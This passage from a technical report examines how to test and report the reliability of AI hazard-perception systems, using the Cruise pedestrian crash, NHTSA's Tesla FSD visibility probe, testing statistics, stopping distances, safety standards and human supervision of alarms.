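Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her, just as she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi had about 2.1 seconds to react to that collision and start braking in time. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the crash "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figures, unless it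 assumes the software would react as slowly as a person. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough time, and adds that speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk may have broken California's road rules.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the taxi would have stayed where it first stopped if it had been running the updated software. The update corrects the response to a collision, which is a narrower problem than failing to anticipate one. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigated how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

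### Driver assistance in glare and dust

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs a driver ready to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either didn't detect that its view had deteriorated or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

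In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must complete before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla says an update to its software for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents and believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions.

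The nine crashes show a weakness in the safeguard itself, because a driver can only make up for a blinded camera if the driver is warned that it is blinded. A failure rate can't be calculated from them without knowing the distance the cars drove in glare, fog and dust.

### Why testing can't cover the combinations

If a system misses a hazard with probability p, the chance of no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no miss in about 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. After n trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

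Suppose the workshop can contain 20 types of hazard. They form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). Testing each combination 300 times would take 57,000 trials for the pairs and 342,000 for the triples. Testing the pairs under every combination of three levels of occlusion, three kinds of light and three distances would take 27 times the 57,000 trials, or about 1.5 million.

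Even then, the tester can't be 95% confident about all the pairs at once. If the system missed 1% of hazards in every pair, about nine of the 190 pairs would still, by luck, pass without a miss. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the tester would need about 820 trials per pair, or 156,000 in total.

The test can also fail good systems. A system with a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in a pair's 300 trials, so it would fail on about 49 pairs. Allowing one miss per pair would reduce that to about 16, but each pair would then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

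These figures assume independent trials, but 300 video frames of one unchained cylinder are closer to a single trial than to 300.

A tester could draw 300 scenes at random from the real site. If the system misses nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that its average miss rate there is below 1%. But suppose one pair of hazards appears in 0.5% of all scenes and the system misses it every time. There is a 22% chance (0.995^300) that none of the 300 scenes contains that pair, and the claim about the average would still be true.

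Road mileage has the same limitation. The October crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. By the 3/n rule, five million miles without such an injury rules out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles. Those miles give almost no information about how the software responds when another vehicle throws someone into the car's lane, because that so rarely happens.

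### What simulation and staged scenes can replace

Staging rare events takes much less time than waiting for them. Suppose a worker falls in front of a moving machine once in 10,000 hours of operation. Recording 300 such falls would take three million hours, but a tester can stage 300 with a dummy in a few weeks. If the system detects all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of falls, which means at most one undetected fall per million hours. This only holds if the figure of one in 10,000 is right and the dummy looks enough like a falling worker. If falls are ten times as common on the real site, undetected falls will be ten times as common too.

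One scene can also test several pairs. Five hazards in a photograph form ten pairs, so 5,700 well-chosen photographs could supply the 57,000 pair trials. However, results within one photograph aren't independent, and a miss could come from crowding in the scene instead of the particular pair.

A simulator can produce complex scenes cheaply and vary one factor at a time. To check its accuracy, testers can stage some scenes for real and rebuild them in the simulator. Suppose each of 200 scenes contains one hazard, and the perception system misses 20 hazards in each version. The miss rates match, but if only four of the misses occur in the same scenes, the simulator is a poor guide to which real scenes will cause misses.

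Developers also can't simulate a scene unless someone thinks of it. Cruise knew what to simulate after the crash, and it spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running extensive simulations to find out whether the failure could recur. Koopman quotes staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A team with that view would probably not have included the scene in its tests beforehand.

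The standard Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next near miss will be of a kind not yet recorded. If 1,000 recorded near misses include 40 kinds that occurred only once, that chance is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The estimate covers only events that were noticed and recorded, so it is likely to be too low where the perception system itself does the recording.

### What a test report should contain

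A buyer needs to know how the system performs in scenes like their own. The report should therefore give recall separately by density, level of occlusion and number of hazards, with the number of cases behind each figure. It should also give recall for combinations of these conditions, at least in the busiest scenes, because the combined loss from crowding and occlusion may not equal the sum of the separate losses. The buyer can then recalculate overall recall for the mix of scenes on their own site.

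Reports should give results for the worst groups beside the average, but a small group can look better or worse than it is by chance. If a group contains 20 hazards and the system finds them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If a report has 20 groups of 20 hazards and the true miss rate is 10% in every group, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 25% or more. Testers should therefore retest the worst group on new scenes before drawing conclusions about it.

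Evaluations should report false alarms per hour as well as per image. A camera that checks a walkway once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, the system produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. Few crews would tolerate that many, even though the system is correct on 99.9% of safe images.

The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would make a good template for reporting performance by condition. The agency asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD detects an object, and the greatest at which it classifies one, in each of clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Unlike average precision, these figures can be used directly to calculate a safe speed.

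### Operating conditions and speed

Operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which a developer declares a system fit. "Building sites in daylight" is too broad a description if the system was tested with no more than ten people in view. Time of day can matter as much as place. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a California school zone at about 8:30 on a January morning. The same street is probably a much simpler scene at 11 a.m.

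A limit is useful only if something reliable detects when the scene exceeds it. A crowd limit shouldn't depend on the detector's own count. In the Hajj videos, the counts from two of the three models tended to fall as the crowd grew, so a monitor based on them could have shown the scene as well within the limit. A turnstile count or the site's work schedule doesn't have this weakness.

Where visibility varies, the machine can change its speed instead of stopping work. The distance it needs to stop is

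s = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before braking begins and a the deceleration. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that can detect people 40 metres away can travel at up to 58 km/h and still stop in time for someone standing there. If fog cuts the detection distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to 33 km/h.

The same formula applies to places that the sensors can't see. If a parked van 8 metres ahead could hide a person about to step out, the vehicle should travel at no more than about 22 km/h. At 3 metres from the van, the limit is 12 km/h, unless the vehicle has moved over far enough to see behind it. Applying this rule to every hidden corner would slow traffic to a crawl, so developers have to make assumptions about what might reasonably emerge, and they should state them. A driving model may speed up instead, as AutoVLA did in most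 of the cases where its plan led to a collision only when Guo and Song hid the hazard.

### Simple safeguards and safe stops

Some safeguards work without identifying what they detect. A laser scanner can stop a machine when anything enters a marked zone, and a vapour sensor can cut the power to the grinder whether or not a camera has detected the solvent. The Cruise taxi had functions of this kind. Its software no longer recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but the taxi braked because something occupied the space ahead. Later, her body held back one of the wheels, and the difference in wheel speeds triggered the final stop. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

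These safeguards help only if the failure they are meant to catch doesn't also affect them. A second program that uses the same blinded camera adds little. The safeguards also cause false stops, because a laser scanner reacts to a drifting plastic sheet as it does to a person.

How an automated vehicle stops needs as much thought as how it detects hazards. After a failure, the vehicle should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop, not necessarily the one with the least risk. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor collision with another car, but dangerous if a person is under the vehicle. The taxi began to move again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval, because its recent records showed that a pedestrian had probably been hit and that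 it had then lost track of them.

The right default action depends on the machine. A forklift can usually stop where it is, while a drone has to land somewhere and a crane may be holding a load over people. If the system can't identify what it has just hit, staying still is normally the safer choice for a wheeled machine.

### What standards and EU rules require

Cruise's maintenance records showed no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The equipment worked as designed, but the design wasn't good enough for the situation. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency, which is the subject of ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the safety of a road vehicle's intended functions. Under the standard, developers should find the conditions that trigger such failures. They should also show that the remaining risk is acceptable, both from known hazardous scenarios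 and from unknown ones, of which overlapping hazards are an obvious source.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes the same approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring during use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe where it will operate. Developers choose and defend their own performance targets. None of the three standards sets a minimum recall for crowded scenes or partly hidden objects, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

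EU law is more specific about fully automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to define the operating conditions, and the vehicle must recognise when it reaches their limits. After an accident, the vehicle must stop and can't resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. The Cruise taxi might have passed self-checks alone, because it had no fault for them to detect. The regulation also suggests a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to rely mostly on simulation, staged tests and analysis to show that a vehicle meets the target.

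The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive applies to workshop machines until a new regulation replaces it in January 2027. It requires manufacturers to first design out hazards as far as possible, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. A camera that warns people about an exposed blade is therefore no substitute for a guard that could cover it.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their accuracy, and to be designed so that human supervisors can stay alert to over-reliance. These duties don't apply to AI safety components in regulated products before August 2027, and the Act leaves cars largely to the vehicle rules.

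### Advice and control

A system that only advises can help even if it misses many hazards. Suppose an inspector finds 70% of the hazards in a workshop and the system finds 60%. If their misses are independent and the inspector follows up every report, together they find 88%.

This depends on the inspector continuing to search. An inspector who only checks what the system reports finds at most 60% of the hazards, compared with 70% when working alone. To match that 70%, the inspector must still find at least a quarter of the hazards that the system misses, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. A fair trial would therefore compare what the inspector and the system find together with what the inspector finds alone.

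When the system controls a machine, no one checks its output before the machine acts. A false alarm that wastes a minute of an inspector's time can make a vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry. The language model that Adil and colleagues tested is also too slow for emergency braking. It took 2.4 seconds per image, long enough for a vehicle at 18 km/h to travel 12 metres. That delay is harmless in a daily inspection.

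### Can people catch the system's mistakes?

People who hear many false alarms stop responding to alarms, a problem often called the cry-wolf effect. The walkway camera with 29 false alarms per shift raises about 144 in a five-day week. If two real hazards arise in that week and the camera detects 90% of them, only one alarm in 81 is real, and few crews would keep responding at that rate.

How a crew responds to alarms can reverse the ranking of two systems. If a system finds 90% of hazards but the crew acts on only 60% of its alarms, the crew deals with 54% of the hazards. If a system with fewer false alarms finds 70% and the crew acts on 95% of its alarms, the crew deals with 67%. In Adil and colleagues' test, adding a detector to Gemma-3 4B cut recall from 57.0% to 43.7% but removed most of the false alarms. If workers act on every alarm from the version with the detector, the model alone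 is better only if they act on at least 77% of its alarms, about three-quarters of which are false.

When a system rarely fails, its supervisor has little reason to keep watching. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A late alert doesn't solve this problem, because the driver still needs time to react. Exponent puts a typical driver's reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 to 90 metres in that time, before the brakes take effect.

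Remote supervision adds a further delay, so a human check works only if the machine waits for it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the crash. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps, but the taxi was already pulling over, so the staff had no chance to use this information, which the software lacked.

### When an imperfect system still beats inspection

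People also miss hazards, so AI perception systems should be compared with how well people do now. The Cruise crash allows an unusually detailed comparison. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have needed 2 to 3 seconds to respond and about 1.1 seconds to brake, more than the 2.9 seconds available. Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second after she landed in its lane, while a driver expecting a hazard takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. But Exponent also writes that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and, unlike the taxi, wouldn't have driven on without looking.

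Koopman objects that Exponent's account changes its standard of comparison. The industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so it is a weak defence to say that a tired or distracted driver would also have crashed.

In image tests, the best models are close to people at finding visible details on VisualNeedle but far behind them at reasoning about hidden objects on O-Bench. The people in these comparisons were deliberately searching the image, whereas on most sites nobody is looking most of the time.

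The best argument for using imperfect detectors is that they can find hazards sooner by checking more often. Suppose an inspector visits once a week and finds 80% of the hazards present. A new hazard appears 3.5 days before the next visit on average, and the inspector misses some hazards on several visits, so the average time to discovery is 5.25 days. A camera that checks once a day and finds only 40% of hazards each time, independently of earlier checks, takes 2 days on average.

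The advantage shrinks if the camera keeps missing the same hazards, as Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do in repeated attempts on PaSBench. In the extreme case, the camera finds 40% of hazards at its first check and never finds the rest, so a site that relied on it alone would leave 60% of its hazards in place indefinitely. If the weekly inspections continue and the crew can handle the camera's false alarms, the average time to discovery is still about 3.4 days, well below the 5.25 days with the inspector alone.
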